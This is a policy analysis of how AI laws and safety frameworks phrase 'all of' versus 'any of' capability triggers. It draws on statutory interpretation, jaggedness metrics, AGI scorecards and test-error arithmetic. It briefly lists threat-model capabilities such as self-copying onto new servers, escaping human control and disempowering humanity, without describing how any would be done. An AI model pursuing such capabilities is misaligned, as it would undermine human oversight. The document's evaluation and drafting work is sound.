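# All-of and any-of capability definitions in AI laws and safety frameworks

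## What is a capability trigger, and what do "all of" and "any of" mean in one?

A capability trigger is a condition in a law, contract or company safety policy that imposes a duty once an AI model can do certain things. The duty might be to test the model, guard it against theft, report to a regulator, or stop building it. Many triggers name more than one ability, so their drafters must choose how the abilities combine.

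Suppose a rule lists three abilities that can trigger a duty for a model's developer: writing working attack software, running for a week without supervision, and copying itself onto new servers. A model has the first two abilities but can't copy itself. If the rule requires all three, the developer has no duty yet. If any one is enough, the duty already applies. It has probably applied for a while, because it began with the first ability and the two are unlikely to have appeared on the same day.

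Each condition in a trigger is an *element*. An *all-of* (or conjunctive) definition covers a model only when every element is present, while an *any-of* (or disjunctive) definition covers it when at least one is. Three elements allow eight patterns of presence and absence, of which one satisfies the all-of definition and seven satisfy the any-of definition. For n elements, the figures are 1 and 2ⁿ − 1, out of 2ⁿ. These counts are not probabilities, because abilities tend to improve together, but the gap between the two definitions widens with each added element.

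### If-then commitments and thresholds

In AI policy, a capability trigger usually appears in an *if-then commitment*. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the general form: if a model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or development if it needs more time to put them there. In the paper's worked example, the trigger, or "tripwire", is the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. A developer whose model has that ability may deploy it only where a determined user would reliably fail to get the advice. It must also store the model's weights, the learned numbers that make the model work, where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them. A developer that can't do this should not deploy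 the model, or even keep it.

People who disagree about when a dangerous ability will arrive can sign the same if-then commitment, which is part of its appeal. Those who expect the ability soon also expect safeguards soon, while those who think it will never arrive expect to do little beyond some testing. But the commitment's value depends on its trigger. Someone worried about weapons advice next year gains very little from a trigger that also requires some unrelated ability ten years off.

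AI companies write such commitments into *frontier safety frameworks*, published policies on which abilities call for which safeguards. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, counted twelve of these frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine contained *capability thresholds*, levels of ability at which the company has to act. At least one prominent framework has since become looser. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, originally promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by the research group GovAI. Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026, and a 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* puts the capability thresholds in a table of recommendations for the whole industry. Lawmakers have also taken up the idea, and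 GovAI counts the company frameworks among the foundations of California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) distinguishes capability thresholds from risk thresholds, which concern the likelihood and severity of harm, and from compute thresholds. *Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. The two best-known compute thresholds, both given in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), are 10²⁵ operations in the EU AI Act and 10²⁶ in a Biden executive order that the White House rescinded in January 2025. Compute is easier to measure than capability, but *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) describes it as "only a very crude proxy for capabilities and risk" and recommends using it as a first filter, followed by capability thresholds. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for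 Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) points out that capability is also an imperfect proxy for risk.

A compute threshold is a single condition, so "all of" and "any of" don't apply to it. A bill can include an all-of definition but base its duties on a compute threshold instead. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in the US Senate. Its definition of artificial superintelligence requires "all of the characteristics" on a list of three. But developers would have to take part in federal testing if they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, even if the model had none of those characteristics. Those who didn't would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. Before worrying about an all-of definition in a bill, it helps to check whether any duty depends on it.

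### Nested lists

Real triggers often put one kind of list inside the other. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced new criteria for which risks the company tracks. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a capability meets them only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and "immediate or irreversible". This is an all-of list of five conditions, the last of which is an any-of list of two: A and B and C and D and (E or F).

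The reverse arrangement has an "or" on the outside, and each branch requires several things at once, as in (A and B) or (C and D). OpenAI's highest cyber threshold, Critical, has this structure. One branch covers finding and building working exploits against many well-defended systems without human help, and the other covers planning and executing whole attacks from a single high-level goal. Either branch alone is enough to fire the trigger, but both are hard to meet, so it may well fire late.

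G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, uses a plain "or" between abilities. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes its policy, under which reaching the threshold for biological threats "and/or" offensive cybersecurity brings in the same level of safeguards.

A definition that mixes "and" with "or" can be ambiguous without brackets. "A and B or C" could mean (A and B) or C, which five of the eight possible combinations of capabilities satisfy, or A and (B or C), which three satisfy. A model that has only C meets the definition only on the first reading.

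### Exemptions and the word "not"

A model falls outside an all-of trigger for A, B and C if it lacks at least one of them, but it falls outside an any-of trigger only if it lacks all three.

Ordinary English blurs the difference between "all of" and "any of". If a law exempts any model that "does not have A, B, and C", it is unclear whether a model with A and B but not C is exempt. The U.S. Supreme Court considered a sentencing statute with this wording in *Pulsifer v. United States* (2024). Mark Pulsifer faced a fifteen-year minimum sentence for a drug offence. To avoid it, he had to show, among other things, that he did not have (A) more than four criminal-history points, (B) a prior three-point offence, and (C) a prior two-point violent offence. He had A and B but not C. He argued that he qualified because he did not have all three, while the government argued that any one of them disqualified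 him. Federal appeals courts had split four to three on the question, and the Supreme Court sided with the government by six to three.

The majority's reasoning applies quite well to AI. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that both readings are grammatical, so the content of the list has to determine which one is right. "Don't drink and drive" forbids the combination, since the two are usually dangerous only together. An instruction not to eat and drink before surgery forbids each, since either alone can do harm. In Kagan's view, replacing "and" with "or" would not have made the statute clear, because the same dispute would have arisen in reverse.

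Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) observe in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* that complex catastrophic acts, such as planning a biological attack, rarely rest on one narrow skill and need reasoning, coding and domain knowledge together. This favours "all of", because the danger comes from the combination. An ability to break into hardened computer systems seems dangerous on its own, which favours "any of". Most lists of AI abilities probably contain both kinds, which is a reason not to apply a single "all of" or "any of" to the whole list.

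Kagan also argued that Pulsifer's reading made item A redundant, because anyone with a three-point offence and a two-point offence already has five points. AI lists can have the same fault. A model that can carry out an entire cyber attack can presumably also write attack code. If an all-of list includes both abilities, the code-writing element is redundant, since any model that passes the harder test has passed the easier one. In an any-of list, the harder element is the redundant one, because a model that meets it will already have met the easier one.

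A drafter can easily remove the ambiguity by writing "has none of the following" or "lacks at least one of the following", whichever is meant. The drafter should also consider whether the trigger imposes a duty or grants an exemption, because "any of" would subject more developers to the duty or exempt more of them.

### Hidden conjunctions

Some all-of definitions contain no list and no "and". A *hidden conjunction* is a single phrase that in practice requires many abilities at once.

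In March 2025 Anthropic set a threshold at the ability to "fully automate entry-level AI research work". Taken literally, "fully" means a model must do all of a junior researcher's work, including writing and fixing code, running experiments, reading papers, noticing when a result looks wrong and knowing whom to ask about it. A model that did nine-tenths of this work faster than any person would greatly change the pace of research but still fall short of the threshold.

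"End-to-end", which appears in OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold, means the model must succeed at every step. A network intrusion involves finding a way in, gaining further access rights, moving between machines, staying unnoticed and reaching the target, and a model that can't do one of these doesn't complete the attack, however good it is at the rest. Small weaknesses also compound. A model that succeeds at each step of a ten-step job 95% of the time finishes the job about 60% of the time, if no later step can repair an earlier failure.

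"Most domains" is a looser requirement than "all domains". Hawley and Blumenthal's second characteristic of superintelligence is matching or exceeding human performance across "most domains or tasks", so any share over half is enough. Whether a model reaches that share depends on how ability is divided, and Morris and colleagues mention several ways to do it. Leading theories of cognition use roughly ten to twenty broad categories, an American occupational database lists 232 work activities, and a European one has about 14,000 skills. "Most" would then mean six categories out of ten, 117 activities, or a little over 7,000 skills, and the same model might pass on one list and fail on another. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar's summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* uses the phrase "a broad range of domains or tasks", which doesn't specify a fraction. It also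 adds a separate route, joined by "or", for systems able to plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity.

### Three invented models

The difference between "all of" and "any of" matters mainly because AI models don't gain all their abilities at the same time. Models are *jagged*, meaning they are very strong in some areas and weak in others compared with the human pattern of abilities. In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, an October 2025 talk, the policy researcher Helen Toner gave the example of models that a year earlier had answered around half of a set of PhD-level questions correctly but struggled to tell whether two lines crossed once or twice.

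Readers can try out a definition on three invented profiles. Each score is a percentage of the level a rule requires, so a score of 100 just meets it.

| | Long autonomous work | Breadth of cognitive ability | Self-modification | Cyber attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (specialist) | 40 | 35 | 20 | 150 |
| Model B (one gap) | 130 | 140 | 30 | 125 |
| Model C (even, middling) | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |

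The columns for autonomous work, breadth and self-modification follow the three characteristics in the Senate bill. Cyber attack is among the most common concerns in company frameworks.

Model A resembles the specialist that Morris and colleagues describe, which lacks the breadth to carry out complex plans alone and depends on people to fill its gaps. They think such a system arguably poses less risk of escaping human control, but that offers little protection if the person filling the gaps is a criminal. Real models have resembled Model B. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) scored GPT-5, then a leading model, at 57% of the way to human-level general intelligence, while models at the time scored near 0% on storing long-term memories. Model C is mainly for comparison.

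An all-of rule over the four columns catches none of the three models, while an any-of rule catches Models A and B but not C. For a model like C, the choice between "all of" and "any of" hardly matters, because the outcome depends on where the drafter sets the required levels. If the drafter deletes the cyber column, the any-of rule still catches Model B but misses Model A, the most capable of the three at cyberattacks, because the rule covers only the capabilities it lists.

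The choice between "all of" and "any of" also determines when a duty begins. If three abilities arrive in 2027, 2028 and 2035, an any-of duty begins in 2027 and an all-of duty in 2035. If the last ability never appears, the all-of duty never begins. Either date can be wrong. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

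All-of and any-of triggers also differ in how much must be proved. If a regulator has to show that a trigger applies to Model B, it needs one convincing demonstration under an any-of rule. Under an all-of rule it needs four, and it will fail on self-modification. Often, however, the burden of proof is on the developer, which must act unless it can make a *rule-out*, a finding that the model does not reach the threshold. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 multiple companies released models with additional safeguards because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices developing biological weapons. When the developer bears the burden, it needs only one rule-out for an all-of trigger, and may choose the easiest element, but it needs a rule-out for every element of an any-of trigger.

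Drafters can add a buffer, so that the duty starts when test results suggest an ability is near rather than when it is plainly there. This is possible because testers mostly set tasks that are easier than the dangerous task itself, as the Carnegie Endowment explains. A buffer helps with Model C, which is 20 points short on every ability, but does very little for Model B under an all-of rule, where it would have to be 70 points wide.

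## How do uneven abilities change when each kind of trigger fires?

An all-of trigger fires when a model's weakest ability on the list reaches its required level, and an any-of trigger fires when the strongest one does. The scores for Models A, B and C measure each ability against its required level, with 100 meaning that the ability has reached it. A model's lowest score is its *floor* and its highest is its *peak*, and the scores in between don't affect when either trigger fires.

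The three models rank in opposite orders by floor and by peak. Model C has the highest floor, at 80, followed by Model B at 30 and Model A at 20. Model A has the highest peak, at 150, followed by Model B at 140 and Model C at 80. An all-of rule depends on the floor, so Model C is the closest to needing safeguards, even though it falls short of the required level in every ability, and Model A, the expert hacker, is the furthest away.

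Suppose the next version of each model scores 25% higher in all four columns. Model C rises from 80 to 100 in each and sets off both kinds of trigger on the same day. Model B's lowest score rises from 30 to 37.5, so an all-of duty is still a long way off, while an any-of duty has applied all along. An any-of trigger can therefore give warning years earlier than an all-of trigger when a model's abilities are uneven, but it gives no earlier warning when they are even.

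### How many years apart

Ability i first reaches its required level on date Tᵢ. If the tests are error-free, an any-of trigger fires on the earliest of these dates, min(T₁, …, Tₙ), and an all-of trigger fires on the latest, max(T₁, …, Tₙ). The all-of trigger fires even later if the abilities appear in separate models and the rule applies to each model separately.

The gap between the first and last abilities to arrive depends on how their arrival dates vary. In a simple case, every ability has the same expected date, and the true dates are independent and normally distributed around it with a standard deviation of one year. With three abilities, the first arrives on average about 0.85 years before the expected date and the last about 0.85 years after it, a gap of 1.7 years. With ten abilities, the average gap is 3.1 years.

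| Abilities on the list | Average gap, independent dates | Average gap, correlation of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 years | 0.6 years |
| 3 | 1.7 years | 0.8 years |
| 5 | 2.3 years | 1.2 years |
| 10 | 3.1 years | 1.5 years |

Assuming that the dates are independent is unrealistic, because a shortage of chips would delay most abilities together and a better training method would bring many of them forward. The last column therefore treats each date's deviation from its expected value as the sum of a shared part, with variance r, and a part specific to that ability, with variance 1 − r. Any two dates then have correlation r. The shared part moves the earliest and latest dates equally, so it doesn't affect the gap between them. The individual parts have a standard deviation of √(1 − r), so the gap is multiplied by that factor, and a correlation of 0.75 halves it. *A Definition of AGI* cites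 two 2024 studies that found AI systems' abilities highly correlated with the compute used in their initial training. That makes an r well above zero plausible but doesn't determine its value.

The gap grows slowly as the list gets longer. Going from three abilities to ten adds about 1.4 years, and only half of that comes from the all-of duty starting later. Uncertainty matters more because the gap is proportional to it. If the standard deviation is three years, the gap is about five years for three abilities and nine for ten.

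A single late ability can matter more than either. Suppose forecasters expect two abilities at the start of 2028 and a third at the start of 2034, each with a standard deviation of one year. On average, the any-of trigger then fires around the middle of 2027 and the all-of trigger around the start of 2034, some 6.6 years later. Correlation barely narrows the gap, which is still 6.3 years with r at 0.75, because shared shocks move all three dates together and the third ability is still expected six years after the first two.

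The normal distribution also assumes that every ability arrives eventually. If each of three abilities independently has a 90% chance of arriving by 2040, an all-of duty has a 73% chance of being in force by then. With ten abilities, the chance is 35%. An any-of duty is almost certain to be in force by 2040 in both cases.

### Floors, peaks and caution

A dangerous-capability trigger is meant to detect strength, so one that depends on a model's weakest ability can fire too late. *On Jaggedness* (2026), a short essay, points out that by the time a very uneven model matches people at its worst task, its average and best performance will be far beyond theirs. Worst-case performance is then a lagging indicator. The essay calls relying on it "closer to the opposite of caution", although judging a system by its weakest part usually seems careful, as when engineers rate a chain by its weakest link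 because one broken link drops the load.

According to the essay, best-case performance matters more where one success is enough, as when a single correct proof settles a problem. Worst-case performance still matters more where a single failure can do irreversible harm, as when a chatbot worsens a user's psychosis. Best-case performance therefore seems to be the right measure for a cyberattack trigger, since an attacker can try many times and needs to succeed only once. A rule about whether a model may give medical advice unsupervised should use worst-case performance.

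Some dangers come from a strength combined with a weakness. The essay's example is a model that is good at explaining bioweapons but bad at judging the intentions of the person asking. Morris and colleagues use a borrowed phrase, the "Golem Problem", for a system that has superhuman ability in a narrow field but lacks the common sense to operate safely. A list of strengths can't pick out this combination, whether it is all-of or any-of. The drafter would have to write "has A and lacks B". An all-of list that includes good judgement would exempt a model that is dangerous because its judgement is poor.

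### Putting a number on jaggedness

*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) recounts the experiment with 758 consultants that introduced the phrase "jagged frontier". Using a language model greatly improved the consultants' results on work within the model's abilities, but worsened them on a task that was about as hard but beyond the model. How hard a task seems to people is therefore a poor guide to whether a model can do it.

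In January 2026 Morris and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, proposed a way to measure this unevenness. They start from a human reference group, either a representative sample of adults or experts in the task. People have uneven skills too, so a model with the usual human pattern of strengths and weaknesses counts as smooth. For each task i, they take the model's score xᵢ, subtract the human average μᵢ, and divide by the human standard deviation σᵢ. The result is a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which the model stands above or below the average person. They then clip it at a limit C:

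z′ᵢ = max(−C, min(C, (xᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ))

With C at 3, a model that scores eight standard deviations above the human mean on a task is counted as three above. Without the clip, one extremely high result could outweigh all the others. Morris and colleagues concede that the limit is somewhat arbitrary and suggest tying it to a human percentile. The 99.9th percentile, for instance, corresponds to a z-score of about 3.1.

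Their *jaggedness index* J is the standard deviation of the clipped scores over all N tasks, where z̄′ is the average clipped score:

J = √[(1/N) Σ (z′ᵢ − z̄′)²]

An index of 0 means the model is above or below people by the same amount at everything. The largest possible value is C.

The paper works through an example with two Google models and two tests. On AIME 2025, a mathematics contest, the human reference group averaged 6.24 points, with a standard deviation of 3.5. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, people averaged 64.2%, with a standard deviation of 22.8 percentage points.

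| Model | Maths score | Maths z-score | Visual score | Visual z-score | Average z-score | Index J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 | 1.99 | 41% | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 | 2.29 | 75% | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

With two tasks, J is half the distance between the two z-scores. It fell by about 0.6 from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro because the visual score, which had been the lower of the two, rose by 1.49 standard deviations, while the maths score rose by 0.30. If a rule listed both abilities and set each required level at the human average, Gemini 2.5 Pro would meet the any-of version but fail the all-of version, and Gemini 3 Pro would meet both.

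Two tasks can't establish a trend. Morris and colleagues present the figures as an illustration of the method and leave measuring real models' jaggedness to later research. Another problem is that both tests have a maximum score. A perfect score gives a z-score of 2.50 on AIME, which has fifteen questions, and 1.57 on ARC-AGI-1. Gemini 3 Pro had almost no room left to improve at maths, so nearly any further progress on the two tests would lower the index. A model with full marks on both would have an index of about 0.47, however uneven its abilities were on harder tasks.

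The index also omits information needed to apply a trigger. It is 0 for any model with equal ability across all tasks, whether that ability is low or high. Because scores are clipped at a limit, the index doesn't show how far a peak rises above it, and a rule may set its threshold for cyberattack or biology in that range. The result depends on which tasks the testers include. The method also compares models and people without tools, although in practice both use them. A regulator would get more use from the profile, the list of separate scores, than from the single number.

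Morris and colleagues recommend that safety policy track both the general floor and the peaks. Company frameworks mostly track peaks in particular dangerous abilities. Morris and colleagues think a rising floor also matters, because general competence makes new peaks more likely and lets a model carry out complicated plans. But tracking only the floor could miss a sudden peak, and very uneven systems might transform parts of society long before they were competent at everything. The argument for tracking peaks seems right. The claim that a higher floor leads to dangerous peaks is plausible, but the paper offers no data for it.

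Their "floor" is also looser than the one in an all-of definition. It means a general baseline of ability, and they expect some valleys to remain below it. Under an all-of definition, a single valley below the floor keeps the duty from applying.

### A profile with a zero in it

The best-known attempt to score a whole profile of abilities is *A Definition of AGI*, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published in October 2025. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It assigns ten points to each of ten domains, which come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists built from a century of test results.

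| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

In the two years between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the total score more than doubled and the number of domains at zero fell from four to one, so the lowest domain score was still zero. GPT-5 would have met a rule requiring full marks in any one domain, through either reading and writing or mathematics, while GPT-4 would not. Both models would have failed a rule requiring at least one point in every domain.

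The remaining zero was for long-term memory storage, the ability to learn and keep new information. The test questions include recalling yesterday's conversation and formatting a balance sheet to a standard the user explained earlier in the week. Developers partly made up for the gap with very long context windows, which let a model consider a lot of text at once. Hendrycks and colleagues called such workarounds "capability contortions" and doubted that this one would scale to jobs that need days or weeks of accumulated context.

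*A Definition of AGI* (2025) compares a mind to an engine whose weakest parts limit its power, and warns that a system with a total score of 90% but no memory storage would still be badly impaired. *From Checklists to Clusters* (Reynolds, 2025) similarly criticizes giving every domain equal weight. The definition avoids this problem because only 100% counts as AGI, and a model can't reach that score with a gap in any domain. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) reads the definition the same way, and concludes that the systems tested in 2025 do not pass because they lack parity across the full profile.

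These scores are out of date, and no one seems to have published equivalent scores for a late-2026 model. Later evidence on memory is thin. One Useful Thing's *The Shape of AI*, an essay from the time of GPT-5.2, called memory a weak spot with very little improvement, but it appears to rely on the same ten-domain results. Enterprise DNA, a training vendor, summarised a 2026 Google DeepMind paper as finding that models still trail the average person in learning from new experience and keeping context over long interactions, though a vendor's summary deserves limited weight.

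In a more recent trial, described in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) asked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would need no more than twenty minutes of human attention a month. The model screened 22 ideas, chose a service that tells equipment sales reps about upcoming park and water projects, read the public agendas of 201 local governments for its first issues, and began to set up scheduled tasks. Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, would have been impressed if a team of MBA students had given him the plan, but he halted the experiment before the business launched. Running it for months would have tested whether the model could learn from its customers and remember what it learned. The zero from 2025 can't be assumed to be a current limit, but this trial doesn't show that the weakness has gone.

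### Is jaggedness shrinking?

Some of the abilities where AI models were weakest have improved quickly. ARC-AGI-3 puts models in unfamiliar interactive environments and requires long sequences of actions. Earlier in 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 79% on the standard setup, as Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026). An all-of rule that included this test would have looked far from being met in spring and much closer by autumn. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* concludes that any finding that AI can't do something needs retesting on every new model.

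Other gaps remain, and they seem to be in work that is hard for a computer to check. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updates METR's estimates of how long a task AI models can complete, measured by the time people need for it. On the original tasks, that length had doubled every four months. The update added more open-ended work, and Newsroom America reports the results in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff judged none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A likely reason is that developers train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best where a computer can check the answer. It is harder to apply to choosing a research direction,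 because it may take months to find out whether the choice was right.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examined how coding agents were speeding up the company's own research and found that their abilities were uneven within that one job. The agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs and completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of trained models (figures from Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). If a rule about automated AI research listed these three kinds of work and set a 50% success threshold for each, the any-of version would have fired but the all-of version would not, because the agents fell short on the research tasks and the inference coding.

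Observers disagree about what kinds of weaknesses remain. Mollick argues that the jaggedness of Fable 5.2 is no longer about simple errors. The model rebuilt a notoriously hard 1941 literature course by W. H. Auden, and Mollick's checks found no major mistakes, but the first version was accurate and joyless, and the model didn't detect this. *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities* (Bhatia, 2026) argues that models can still make basic blunders. It trains a language model from scratch on a sliding-tile puzzle, which is better evidence of how such blunders arise than of how often the latest models make them. Mollick tested a newer and far stronger model, but on a handful of projects that one person chose.

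Mollick also limits the discussion to work on a computer, and AI's weaknesses are greater outside it. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which found that robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks. A definition that requires a model to match people at "all tasks" could therefore remain unmet until a machine can do chores such as loading a dishwasher.

Whether jaggedness is increasing or decreasing overall depends on how ability is measured. *On Jaggedness* argued in May 2026 that the gap between best and worst performance was growing, but in the Gemini example it shrinks. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI ability has no scale on which one step always means the same amount of improvement. If so, there is no neutral way to say whether a ten-point gain in maths is larger than a ten-point gain in visual reasoning, and the question of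 the overall trend may have no single answer.

Drafters need to know how many years separate the first ability to reach its threshold from the last, which is easier to measure than unevenness itself. That gap depends on the speed of progress as well as on unevenness. Suppose one ability trails another by a factor of eight in the length of task a model can manage, and both lengths double every four months. The trailing ability then reaches the same level a year later. If the lengths doubled every year instead, it would take three years, although the abilities would be just as uneven. Fast progress can therefore bring all-of and any-of dates closer together even if models stay as uneven as before. It does little to close the gap for an ability that improves more slowly, and in late 2026 judgement looks like the most likely example.

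Morris and colleagues think jaggedness is more likely to last than not, but they allow that a sufficiently advanced system might direct its own learning and remove its remaining weaknesses. *On Jaggedness* expresses more doubt that any particular human skill will stay beyond the reach of AI, but still describes a hypothetical system that could reproduce Einstein's 1905 discoveries and yet be worse at selling business software than the best human.

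Even if the passing-phase view is right, it gives little support to all-of triggers. On that view, a model's weakest abilities catch up last because the model has to be very capable before it can repair them itself. An all-of duty would therefore begin only after the self-improvement that the Hawley-Blumenthal bill lists as one of its three warning signs.

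## How do testing errors add up under each rule?

The dates in the previous section were based on error-free tests. Real tests sometimes miss an ability a model has or report one it lacks. Misses are the main problem for an all-of trigger, and false alarms are the main problem for an any-of trigger. Both problems grow as the list of abilities gets longer.

Doctors face the same problem when they combine several tests for one disease. Böttcher, D’Orsogna and Chou (2025), in *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*, set out the formulas. Let qᵢ be the chance that test i comes out positive. If the model has the ability, qᵢ is the test's detection rate, and if it doesn't, qᵢ is the false-alarm rate. When the tests err independently of one another:

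P(all-of fires) = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

P(any-of fires) = 1 − (1 − q₁) × (1 − q₂) × … × (1 − qₙ)

Medical writers call the all-of rule "believe the negative", because one negative result makes the combined result negative, and the any-of rule "believe the positive". Others call them serial and parallel reading, as in *Evaluation of Two PCR Tests for Coxiella burnetii Detection*, a study of dairy herds. Böttcher and colleagues, however, use "series" and "parallel" for the order in which doctors run the tests. That order doesn't affect the accuracy of either rule.

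### A worked example

Suppose a trigger lists three abilities, and each test detects a real ability 90% of the time and gives a false alarm 5% of the time.

| Abilities the model really has | All-of fires | Any-of fires |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01% | 14% |
| One | 0.2% | 91% |
| Two | 4% | 99% |
| All three | 73% | 99.9% |

The all-of trigger should fire only when the model has all three abilities. Each test misses an ability 10% of the time, so the trigger fails to fire 27% of the time for a model that has all three. With ten abilities on the list, it fails to fire 65% of the time for a model that has all ten. The any-of trigger should fire when the model has at least one of the abilities. For a model with none, it fires wrongly 14% of the time with three abilities on the list and 40% of the time with ten.

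An all-of trigger is most likely to fire by mistake when the model has two of the three abilities. The tests must then detect both and wrongly report the third, which happens about 4% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.05). The trigger therefore rarely fires by mistake, but its failure to fire is fairly weak evidence that the model lacks one of the abilities.

An any-of rule is less sensitive for AI abilities than it is in medicine. A doctor's tests all check for the same disease, so one may catch what another missed, but each AI test checks for a different ability on the list. Model A has only the cyber ability, so if the cyber test misses it, the rule will probably not be triggered.

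Developers test repeatedly, so some of these errors delay a trigger rather than prevent it from firing. If a ten-element all-of trigger has a 35% chance of firing in each round and the rounds are six months apart, it fires about eleven months late on average. Repeated testing also makes a false alarm more likely. The three-element any-of trigger has a 46% chance of firing wrongly at least once in four rounds. Both figures assume that errors are independent between rounds.

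### Exams and drug trials

Exam boards choose between *conjunctive* rules, which require a student to pass every course, and *compensatory* rules, which let a high mark in one course make up for a low mark in another. Yocarini (2019), in *Testing in Higher Education*, compared them in simulations based on Dutch psychology students' results. Conjunctive rules failed more students who deserved to pass, and passed fewer who deserved to fail, than rules that allowed some compensation. Passing an exam corresponds to setting off a trigger, so an all-of trigger is likely to miss more real ability than one based on an average. Wrong decisions are also more common near the pass mark, so Model C, which scores 80 on everything, would cause more false alarms than a flat 5% rate implies.

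Yocarini also cites the psychometrician Frederic Lord, who showed in 1962 that requiring students to pass two imperfect tests is not the best way to find those who have two abilities, even when both are needed. A score far above the pass mark leaves almost no doubt about one ability, so the examiner can accept slightly more doubt about the other. Similarly, even if a danger requires three abilities together, an all-of definition that demands three separate passes may not be the best way to identify it.

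Drug regulators face both kinds of error when a trial measures several outcomes. The US FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) considers independent outcomes that each have a 2.5% chance of a false success. If success on any one of ten outcomes is enough, the overall chance of a false success is about 22%. If a drug must succeed on two outcomes and has an 80% chance of showing a real effect on each, the chance of showing both is 64%.

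The FDA recommends larger trials for all-of designs and does not let companies relax the standard for each outcome to compensate. For any-of designs, it wants companies to limit the overall false-success rate, which usually means a stricter standard for each outcome. In the worked example, each test in a ten-element any-of trigger would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.5% to keep the trigger's overall rate near 5%. Each test in a ten-element all-of trigger would need to detect about 99% of real abilities for the trigger to fire 90% of the time.

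AI regulators who borrow the FDA's arithmetic shouldn't also adopt its priorities, because its guidance is mainly about preventing false claims that a drug works. When testing for a dangerous ability, a miss seems worse than a false alarm, at least where a false alarm leads only to some extra safeguards. In that case, relaxing the required level for each element of an all-of trigger looks like a reasonable correction. Making each test in an any-of trigger stricter is risky because stricter tests are more likely to miss the ability.

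### One success in many attempts

A model may fail a task on one attempt and succeed on the next, so a tester has to decide how many attempts to allow and how many must succeed. Counting one success as enough is an any-of rule applied to attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A model with a 10% success rate therefore has an 81% chance of succeeding at least once in 16 attempts, and practically no chance of succeeding on all 16. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) discusses both measures, which researchers call pass@k (any attempt succeeds) and pass^k (all succeed).

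The formula applies to one task at a time and can't be used on an average over many tasks, because a model may solve some tasks nearly always and others almost never. In *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), a test of financial auditing, Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded 69% of the time on a single try. Putting that average into the formula gives a near-certain chance of at least one success in eight tries and a 5% chance of eight successes in a row. The actual rates were 87% for at least one success and 44% for eight in a row. Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had similar single-try success rates, 29% and 28%, but Kimi's rate of succeeding on all eight tries was close to zero, while Gemini's was 18%.

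The number of attempts in a test should match the threat. If a failed attempt would alert the defenders, the single-try success rate is more relevant. Too few attempts can hide a real ability. A model that succeeds on 2% of attempts will fail every attempt in 72% of 16-attempt evaluations, yet an attacker who tries 100 times has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. Extra attempts are useful only where luck can't produce a success, since random guessing on a four-option question has a 99% chance of giving at least one right answer in 16 tries. If a trigger doesn't specify the number of attempts, the developer has some control over the result.

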